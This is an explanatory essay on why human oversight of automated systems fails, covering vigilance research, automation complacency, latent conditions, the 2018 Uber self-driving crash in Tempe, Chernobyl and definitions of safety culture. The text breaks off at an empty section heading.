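# How organisational pressure and weak safety culture cause human oversight of machines to fail

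## What does a person need in order to catch a machine's errors?

In human oversight, an automated system does the work while a person, the overseer, watches it, ready to correct or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee reactors and chemical plants, and engineers now oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. Overseers sometimes miss errors that look obvious afterwards, and accident researchers have traced many of these misses to managers' decisions about staffing, schedules, training and equipment.

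### Four steps, any of which can fail

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Its example is a radiologist in a hospital where software reads every head scan as it arrives, marks regions that may be bleeding and gives each scan a probability score. The radiologist has to notice when something is off, such as a low score on a scan that shows a thin bright line of blood along the skull. She has to judge whether the discrepancy endangers the patient or is a quirk of the image, then decide whether to overrule the software. If she overrules it, she must change the report before a colleague acts on it. She may have minutes to do all this, but a safety driver has only seconds in a self-driving test car like the one in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

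To notice a possible error, a person needs to be paying attention and able to see the relevant information. To judge whether the machine is wrong, they need to know both the task and the machine. Deciding to act takes some willingness to be wrong in front of others, and intervening takes authority and a working means of doing it. An excellent display is of little use to a radiologist who has no permission to change the report.

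### Seeing less, or waiting longer

Psychologists treat the overseer's problem as one of signal detection. Evidence comes in, some of it misleading, and at some point the overseer either acts or lets the matter pass. Since the machine may or may not have made an error, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer overrules the machine | Overseer lets the output stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
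| **Output is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

How often each outcome occurs depends on how common errors are, on the overseer's sensitivity, and on her stopping threshold. Sensitivity is how well she can tell a dangerous case from a safe one. The stopping threshold, which researchers usually call the "criterion", is how strong the signs of danger must be before she intervenes.

Suppose the radiologist overrules 84 of every 100 wrong outputs and 16 of every 100 right ones. Some months later she overrules only 50 of every 100 wrong ones. If she now overrules only about 2 of every 100 right ones, she can still tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but has become more reluctant to overrule the machine. If she still overrules 16, she has lost some of her ability to tell them apart. The usual mathematical model represents the evidence from right outputs and the evidence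 from wrong ones as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It stays at 2 in the first case and falls to 1 in the second. The two problems call for different help, but a hospital that counts only missed bleeds cannot tell which one she has.

Experts have confused being stricter about reporting a target with being better at recognising one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1961 symposium at which a participant discussed people who, with practice, raised fewer false alarms and also caught more targets. He supposed that they had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained that they had become better at telling targets from everything else. Strictness alone would have reduced both the number of false alarms and the number of targets caught.

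A high threshold can be reasonable, because every false alarm has consequences, such as a late report or an argument with a colleague. According to the theory, the best threshold is higher when real errors are rare or false alarms have serious consequences, and lower when misses do. But the overseer judges by the consequences she feels herself, which may be very different from the consequences for the patient.

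### Why the task is hard even in a good organisation

In 1943 the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich et al., *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). In his laboratory studies, people caught fewer targets as a watch went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour. Many later experiments have found the same decline. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detections over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

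In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She argued that watching for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it, then asked who notices when the alarm has failed. Her conclusion is stronger than the experiments warrant. They show a decline in performance but no sudden collapse at the half hour. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that half of the loss typically comes in the first 15 minutes. Reading a steady stream of scans as a radiologist also differs from watching an empty radar screen, and Klein and Feltmate warn against applying laboratory results to work that differs from the laboratory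 task.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that watchers' thresholds rose while their sensitivity held. In the same year Mackworth and Taylor reported that sensitivity fell. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found lost sensitivity across a wide range of tasks. Critics have since replied that false alarms in many of these experiments start out so rare that they can hardly fall further, so a rising threshold looks like lost sensitivity in the calculations. A watcher whose mind has wandered also produces neither hits nor false alarms, which makes both measures harder to interpret. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call explaining the decline a central challenge for the field. They cite a 2026 paper in which McCarley and colleagues found changes in threshold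 and more lapses of attention but no change in sensitivity.

Nobody disputes that people detect less as a watch goes on, and the findings most useful to an employer are among the oldest. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Newer experiments described by Lupiáñez and colleagues find that interest and motivation slow the decline, so effort matters, but urging people to try harder seems to be a poor way of getting it.

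Apart from boredom, overseers are prone to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it usually works. Bainbridge assumed that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Plant managers tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but this did not solve the problem because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of errors. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. Targets appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. When targets were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms, which is consistent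 with needing stronger evidence before reporting a target. Someone overseeing a very reliable machine encounters errors at the rare end of that range.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, extend the argument to current AI systems, arguing that each satisfactory use adds to people's reliance, while severe failures are too rare to correct it. They offer this as a perspective, with a schematic curve and no measurements. It is plausible, partly because complacency can be reasonable. A radiologist whose last 500 checks found no errors has some reason to check less carefully, but she is there to catch the rare error, and it could be in the next scan.

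Skill also fades without use, which is Bainbridge's central argument. She wrote about the process industries, where operators who had once run a plant by hand now watched a computer run it. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when he takes over. Knowledge of the plant becomes harder to recall too when he rarely uses it. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Those on manual control used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build it up, but someone who must take over in a hurry has to act without it. He takes over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first generation of overseers relied on skills that they had gained from years of manual work and that their successors would never acquire. The systems that fail least may therefore need the most spending on training,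 even if an organisation bought them to save money.

Bainbridge's paper is short and mostly argument, but Gaube and colleagues list the erosion of expertise among the central dilemmas of overseeing AI, citing, among other work, a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists who had worked with AI. Bainbridge also raised a harder problem, which applies even to an overseer whose skills are fresh. Engineers automate a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person, but a person must then confirm that the machine decided correctly. At best, that person can judge whether the result looks acceptable.

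### The error at the controls and the conditions behind it

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the standard account of the less visible causes behind an overseer's miss. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by people at the controls, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions that cause no harm until they combine with some local trigger. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used the term "latent conditions" and pointed out that the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes.

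Latent conditions make errors more likely through time pressure, understaffing, fatigue, poor equipment or inexperience. They also leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that nobody can follow. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, an entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a nurse who misprograms an infusion pump, which is an active failure. The latent condition is that the hospital has bought several different types of pump, which makes the slip more likely.

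Reason took his evidence from the nuclear industry, where an industry body had analysed 180 reports of significant events at plants in 1983 and 1984 and listed 387 root causes. At least 92% of the causes were human, but operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the others lay in maintenance or in managers' decisions. These figures depend on how far back the analysts chose to look, and they come from one industry forty years ago, so the 8% is not a reliable guide to other industries or to today. Reason himself saw a deeper risk, which is that the idea of latent failures explains nothing if people can identify them only in hindsight, one accident at a time.

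His examples are still hard to dismiss. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. The crew had overlooked the doors, but they were also overworked and short-staffed, and management was pressing hard for the ship to keep to a tight schedule.

### The organisation enters the definition

Recent writers on AI include these conditions in their definition of oversight. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks sufficiently, often within "distributed organisational structures and processes" that have economic requirements to meet. Because the activity is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint particular people to the role and train them. Gaube and colleagues also list what those people need. Relevant information must exist and reach them in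 time, they must be able to detect and interpret it, and they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act. The intervention must also be feasible, which depends partly on its expense, the delay it causes and any damage to reputation.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements from an earlier list by Sterz and colleagues: power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Self-control includes not being exhausted, which a work roster can make impossible. Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

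None of this proves that meeting the conditions makes oversight work. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control, by filling in a template. The exercise exposed unclear responsibilities, but nobody measured whether overseers then caught more errors. It is easier to accept that oversight can fail when the conditions are not met. Kasneci and Kasneci write that if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, an organisation can end up with oversight in name only.

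### Three ways an organisation makes its overseers fail

The most obvious reason oversight fails is poor support, meaning that the organisation doesn't give overseers enough time, staff, rest, training, tools, information or authority. An overseer who lacks training or sleep has lower sensitivity, which means she is less able to tell bad outputs from good ones. If she has no time to check the outputs, her sensitivity hardly matters. If she lacks authority, she may see an error and still be unable to stop it.

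Production pressure is pressure to meet schedules, output or revenue goals that competes with safety work. Even when a person can see and understand a machine's errors as well as before, this pressure can make her wait until she is surer of an error before stopping the machine, because she has more to lose each time she intervenes. Gaube and colleagues give the example of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Higher in the organisation, the same pressure leads managers to remove safeguards, such as a second reader or a spare hour. Reason thought that production would tend to win out over safety because money spent on output brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, whereas money spent on safety has no visible result when it works.

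The third cause is weak safety culture. Safety culture is the shared values and practices that determine how an organisation weighs safety against other goals. Where it is weak, the other two causes go uncorrected. Staff do not report near misses, or they report them and nothing changes. Reason describes managers who protect themselves from bad news and blame a poor safety record on careless operators. The radiologist who complains of a backlog receives an email reminding everyone to be vigilant. Mackworth had tested this remedy and found it useless.

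This division helps with analysis, but real cases mix the causes. The *Herald*'s crew had too few people and too tight a schedule, and the schedule made the shortage worse. If a hospital requires a radiologist to read a set number of scans per shift, she has less time to check each one and is also less willing to overrule the software, because doing so puts her further behind. When she misses a bleed at the end of such a shift, an investigator may never establish whether she failed to see it or saw something and did not pursue it.

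## Why did the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash not intervene?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car as its safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's data, video of the driver's face and interviews with staff to reconstruct what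 she missed and what Uber had decided beforehand.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet away and 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times between the two before briefly classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

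At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed Herzberg fully in the car's path and registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking because the company worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. During the pause, the software was meant to check the hazard or the driver to take over, but the car gave no audible warning that the pause had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the engineers' braking limit. For that situation, they had programmed only an alert and a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

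Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected anything, and looked up again with about one second left. So she was already facing the road when the alert sounded, but the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

An attentive driver would have done better. The NTSB took into account that the car was coming out of a curve when the radar detected Herzberg, and that drivers in a curve rarely look beyond their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and it had street lighting and nothing blocking the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and Herzberg appears in the car's video only two seconds before the collision. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that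 people could see much further than the video showed. A police officer driving the same car spotted a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph in a test of how far away a pedestrian could be seen.

### What the driver was looking at

Oversight failed at the first of its four steps. Vasquez did not see what was in front of her, so she never had to judge a doubtful signal or find the courage to overrule the machine. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap of the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

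Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on Vasquez's account from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Before she set off, the camera recorded her taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said instead that the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee. No camera angle shows which account is correct. If the lawyers were right, part of the distraction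 came from her employer, though she would still have been looking away from the road.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. Intervening to prevent the fatal crash was harder because nothing prompted her. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Those are the conditions for automation complacency, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of it.

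### What Uber had decided before that night

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October of that year, the company merged the two jobs. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October, a little under five months before the crash.

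The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that could warn of a collision and brake for pedestrians. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake controller could not prioritise competing commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, since it would not brake hard just to lessen the severity of an unavoidable crash.

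Uber's test division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without any experience of doing so. In Tempe, 16 supervisors oversaw 254 vehicle operators. The company had no fatigue policy, only a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene.

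Uber also had a rule against using phones, and a camera in every car that pointed at the driver. It could not document how often managers watched the recordings, and said they usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Managers still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The stated penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

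### Would changing any one of them have saved Herzberg?

The table groups these facts under the three causes set out earlier and gives a judgement on each. The judgements are based on the NTSB's evidence, but most are not the NTSB's own.

| What was wrong | Main cause | Would changing it alone probably have prevented the death? |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per car instead of two | Production pressure | Probably |
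| No live monitoring of the driver's gaze | Support | Probably |
| Volvo's braking switched off with no equal replacement | Safety culture | Probably |
| Rare checks of driver video | Safety culture | Perhaps |
| No alert during the one-second braking pause | Support | Probably not |
| 16 supervisors for 254 operators | Support | Probably not |
| No fatigue policy | Support | No |
| No safety department or plan | Safety culture | Impossible to say |

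A second operator would probably have helped mainly by being in the car, since few people would spend a third of a drive looking at a phone with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB thought that a second operator would have reminded the driver of her duties, though that person also had a laptop to attend to and could not always watch the road. It also thought that merging the two jobs gave the remaining driver more to do, since she now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

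Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic braking active, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph, a speed pedestrians usually survive. Volvo was assessing its own system, however, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The system's stated upper limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, and the car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, repeated the scene on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

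This decision is also hard to classify. Nothing in the NTSB's account shows that Uber made it to meet a deadline, and the radar conflict was real. But Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems during the nine-month pause in testing after the crash. Uber could have done this work first, but it chose to drive on public roads without the backup or anything as good in its place, so the table lists the decision under safety culture.

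Vasquez looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds about 23 minutes before the crash. A live gaze monitor that chimed after a few seconds and notified a supervisor would have gone off repeatedly before the car returned to the same spot. Reviewing recordings afterwards is a weaker remedy, because it would have helped only if Vasquez had done the same thing on earlier shifts and a manager had happened to choose one of them. Adding supervisors would not have changed much either while managers watched so few recordings.

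Removing the braking pause, which attracted attention because it sounds so reckless, would probably not have saved Herzberg. By the time the software registered an emergency, it was too late to avoid her even with the hardest braking that the engineers allowed. An alert at the start of the pause would have come only about 0.2 seconds before Vasquez looked up anyway. The larger software fault was that the car took more than four seconds to register a hazard. In Uber's simulation, a version of the software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. Braking that early would have prevented the crash, but the safety driver was in the car because everyone expected the software to make mistakes.

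Some of Uber's worst lapses had no part in the crash. Vasquez could have slept for seven hours the night before and had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. It also ruled out drugs, although the police had seen no grounds to test her and Uber never did. The missing policies are still evidence of how Uber ran its test programme. Investigators did not examine rival developers in the same depth, so nobody can tell from this case whether Uber's programme was unusually lax.

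The evidence on production pressure is narrower than popular accounts might suggest. The clearest evidence is Uber's own statement that moving to one operator per car let it put more cars on the road. This is good evidence because Uber had no reason to invent it, but it concerns only one decision.

At least three changes would each probably have prevented the death, and so would a driver who kept her eyes on the road. The death occurred only because all of these defences were missing at once, as in Reason's account of latent conditions. Nobody can therefore single out one cause by asking what would have prevented the crash.

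### Driver first, company second?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as the first contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It then listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

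An analysis on the website Visual Expert calls the NTSB's work largely competent but argues that its conclusion contradicts its own findings. The investigators wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, then named one person's failure to do so as the cause of the crash. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Vasquez, the safety driver, or any other person to respond instantly. But her task did not require an instant response, because an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react, about as long as ordinary drivers get in emergencies.

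There is a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. She had completed at least three weeks of training, some of it on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and she told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers at work. She knew the phone rule. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine profile of her, reports that on her way out of the garage that night she passed a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Complacency may explain a wandering gaze, but it is a poor excuse for starting a television programme, because someone who struggles to stay vigilant can still put a phone away. The streaming began at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The NTSB called her long look on the earlier lap deliberate.

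None of this shows that the driver was exceptional. Uber had caught 18 others using their phones despite making few checks, so it had reason to suspect there were more. By still relying on one person's attention and seldom looking at the recordings, it accepted much of the risk on the public's behalf. Posters do little to reduce that risk, for the same reason that urging watchers to be attentive does little, as Mackworth's experiments showed.

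The NTSB's recommendations are more useful here than its ranking of causes. It issued two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. None called for safety drivers to try harder. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He blamed the driver's phone use and also accused Uber of complacency. The company had removed the second operator when everything seemed to be going well. The NTSB's ranking is defensible as an account of the last six seconds, but the critics' ranking is a better guide to preventing another such crash, because Uber's decisions affected every driver in its fleet.

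### The prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez, who was facing a charge of negligent homicide in September 2020. They declined to charge Uber as a corporation, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected to the narrow scope of the case, which left out her employer.

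On 28 July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reported that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen eventually once the company sent her out without a second employee.

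In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at Data & Society, had already named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that he or she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, whose instruments misled them about the water level, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. But the operator is not always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

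Elish applied the idea to the Tempe crash before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The first headlines were about a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, but coverage shifted to the driver after television showed video of her looking down. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish thought it fairer to ask whether anyone should hold such a job. She noted that Google had redirected its own self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in an emergency.

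Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits part of the case well, most visibly the prosecution. Vasquez had no say in whether she worked alone, whether the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was on or how the software treated pedestrians, and she was the only one prosecutors charged. But Elish was writing about people with limited control over what happened, such as the operators at Three Mile Island, who were looking at their instruments and had bad information. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake pedal and time to use it, and the records of her streaming make it hard to call the blame misplaced. Blaming her also did little to protect the technology. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the NTSB published a long list of the company's failings.

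### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it on 20 December 2018, after an internal and an external review. Each car again carried two people. The one at the wheel only watched the road, while the other logged events and acted as a second observer. Volvo's warning and braking system now stayed on, and Uber removed the one-second pause from its own software.

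A new camera tracked the driver's gaze. If she looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Drivers could spend at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat, down from ten under the old policy, and had to take a break after two. That is a considerable improvement, but two hours is still four times as long as the half hour after which Mackworth's watchers' performance had clearly declined.

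Uber also set up a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and hired people with long experience of safety management to run it. The new department took over operator training from the operations department. Staff signed the phone policy separately instead of finding it in a booklet, and any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The company expected to take four or five years to put its full safety management system in place.

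In 2019 the NTSB judged that the new monitoring and the return of the second operator began to address the failures of supervision. The changes match the gaps investigators had found. But Uber made them all at once and had also cut its testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so it would be hard to tell from a clean record which changes kept drivers watching the road.

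## What is safety culture, and can it be measured?

When the NTSB traced Uber's lapses to an "inadequate safety culture", it was using a term from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, according to the IAEA's *Developing safety culture in nuclear activities* (1998). INSAG first used the term while explaining how operators had broken the rules. Six years later, INSAG applied it to the people who had designed and regulated the reactor.

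### Chernobyl, explained twice

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine would be able to power the plant's pumps briefly as it spun down if the plant lost electricity. They were running the reactor at very low power and had withdrawn almost all of its control rods, which absorb neutrons and so restrain the chain reaction. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

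Soviet experts gave their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August, and INSAG wrote its report the following week. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, named errors and violations of procedure as the major factors in the accident. The operators had run the reactor below its permitted power, switched off automatic shutdowns and carried on after a printout showed that too few control rods remained in the core. INSAG recommended a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures, to be used alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures".

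The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Reactor Badly Flawed, Experts Say* (1986) reported that Soviet officials in Vienna acknowledged serious design flaws. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the official version was that only flagrant violations by the operators could have turned those flaws into a disaster. The delegation left out a fault in the emergency shutdown system. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it, and when a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The operators' attempt to shut down the reactor may therefore have helped destroy it.

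The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revised INSAG's earlier account after two Soviet inquiries. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rod fault in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. Some of the supposed violations had not been violations, because no rule at the time forbade running at such low power, and normal procedures required the operators to disable one of the automatic shutdowns.

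The operators also had poor support. One of the most important safety figures was how much control-rod capacity remained in the core. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators knew that they needed some rods in the core to keep the power evenly distributed, but nobody had taught them that withdrawing too many made the reactor unstable. A Soviet commission, whose report INSAG reprinted, cited psychological research that had found the Chernobyl staff no better and no worse than staff at other Soviet plants.

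INSAG still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level. But it now found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants, including a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

### A definition that everyone claims to meet

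Most later definitions of safety culture build on the one in INSAG's report *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), known as INSAG-4. The report defines safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that makes nuclear safety "an overriding priority" and ensures that each safety issue gets the attention its importance deserves.

This shows a manager what a safety culture should achieve but not which characteristics and attitudes will achieve it. INSAG expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added a long appendix of questions about things an outsider could check. The questions include how often production interferes with scheduled training, whether junior staff can take a safety concern directly to the plant manager, and whether they know that they can. INSAG meant the questions to provoke thought and warned against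 using them as a yes-or-no checklist.

Safety culture still has no agreed definition. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here" and a set of attitudes, beliefs or norms. The choice matters because an inspector will assess the first by watching people work and the second by asking them what they think.

### What an inspector should look for

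Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided culture into three layers. The surface layer is what a visitor can see, such as rules, equipment and habits. The middle layer is the values an organisation professes, and the deepest is the assumptions its members no longer notice. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice to look for places where practice contradicts the professed values and then find out what is driving the practice. Uber had such a contradiction, since it banned drivers from using phones but its managers seldom checked whether they obeyed.

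Schein (2014) described hospitals where persuasion and rules had failed to get enough doctors to wash their hands. Eventually someone sincerely asked groups of doctors why they didn't. They complained of inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals later installed the washing points that are now everywhere. An inspector who saw only that doctors ignored the rule might have concluded that they did not care about infection.

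James Reason described five parts of a safety culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In an informed culture, managers know the current state of their defences. This depends on a reporting culture, in which staff are willing to describe their own errors and near misses. Staff will do that only in a just culture, where honest reports are not punished. In a flexible culture, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant expertise when events speed up, and in a learning culture, the organisation acts on what it finds out. An inspector following Reason would take a sample of near-miss reports and trace what changed after each one. Very few reports would be a bad sign, because staff are probably leaving problems unreported.

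The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by what they do with bad news. In a pathological organisation, managers treat information as a weapon and punish the messenger. In a bureaucratic one, they tolerate the messenger, but the message gets stuck between departments. A generative organisation trains people to bring bad news and acts on it. An inspector using Westrum's scheme would ask what happened to the last few people who reported a problem. The warning from Ignalina fits his bureaucratic type best, because the information reached the other plants but nobody made sure it was acted on.

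The fourth account comes from a regulator. In the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit themselves to emphasising safety over competing goals. The NRC's *Safety Culture Educational Resource* sets out nine traits:

- leaders' safety values and actions
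- work processes
- a questioning attitude
- identifying and resolving problems
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective communication about safety
- a respectful work environment
- continuous learning
- personal accountability

Most of these traits would suit any well-run office, but the NRC adds that they show particularly when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. An inspector therefore learns more about safety culture from one decision to delay a restart than from a year without such a conflict.

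NRC staff felt that the draft traits should cover complacency, and they added it to the policy late, under the questioning attitude. The NRC's statement includes a case that directly concerns overseers, in which security officers at a nuclear plant were found asleep in a "ready room" during their shift. In that and similar security cases, the NRC found complacency, poor management oversight and barriers to raising concerns.

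The policy is not binding. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the commission for calling safety cultures "swell" without requiring plants to have one. The criticism is fair, though the NRC's inspection programme for reactors already included 13 safety culture components. The commission also had reason to be cautious about the nine traits, because a trait such as a questioning attitude would be hard to enforce with fines, and the NRC (2011) admits that the traits "were not developed for inspection purposes".

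### What a survey measures

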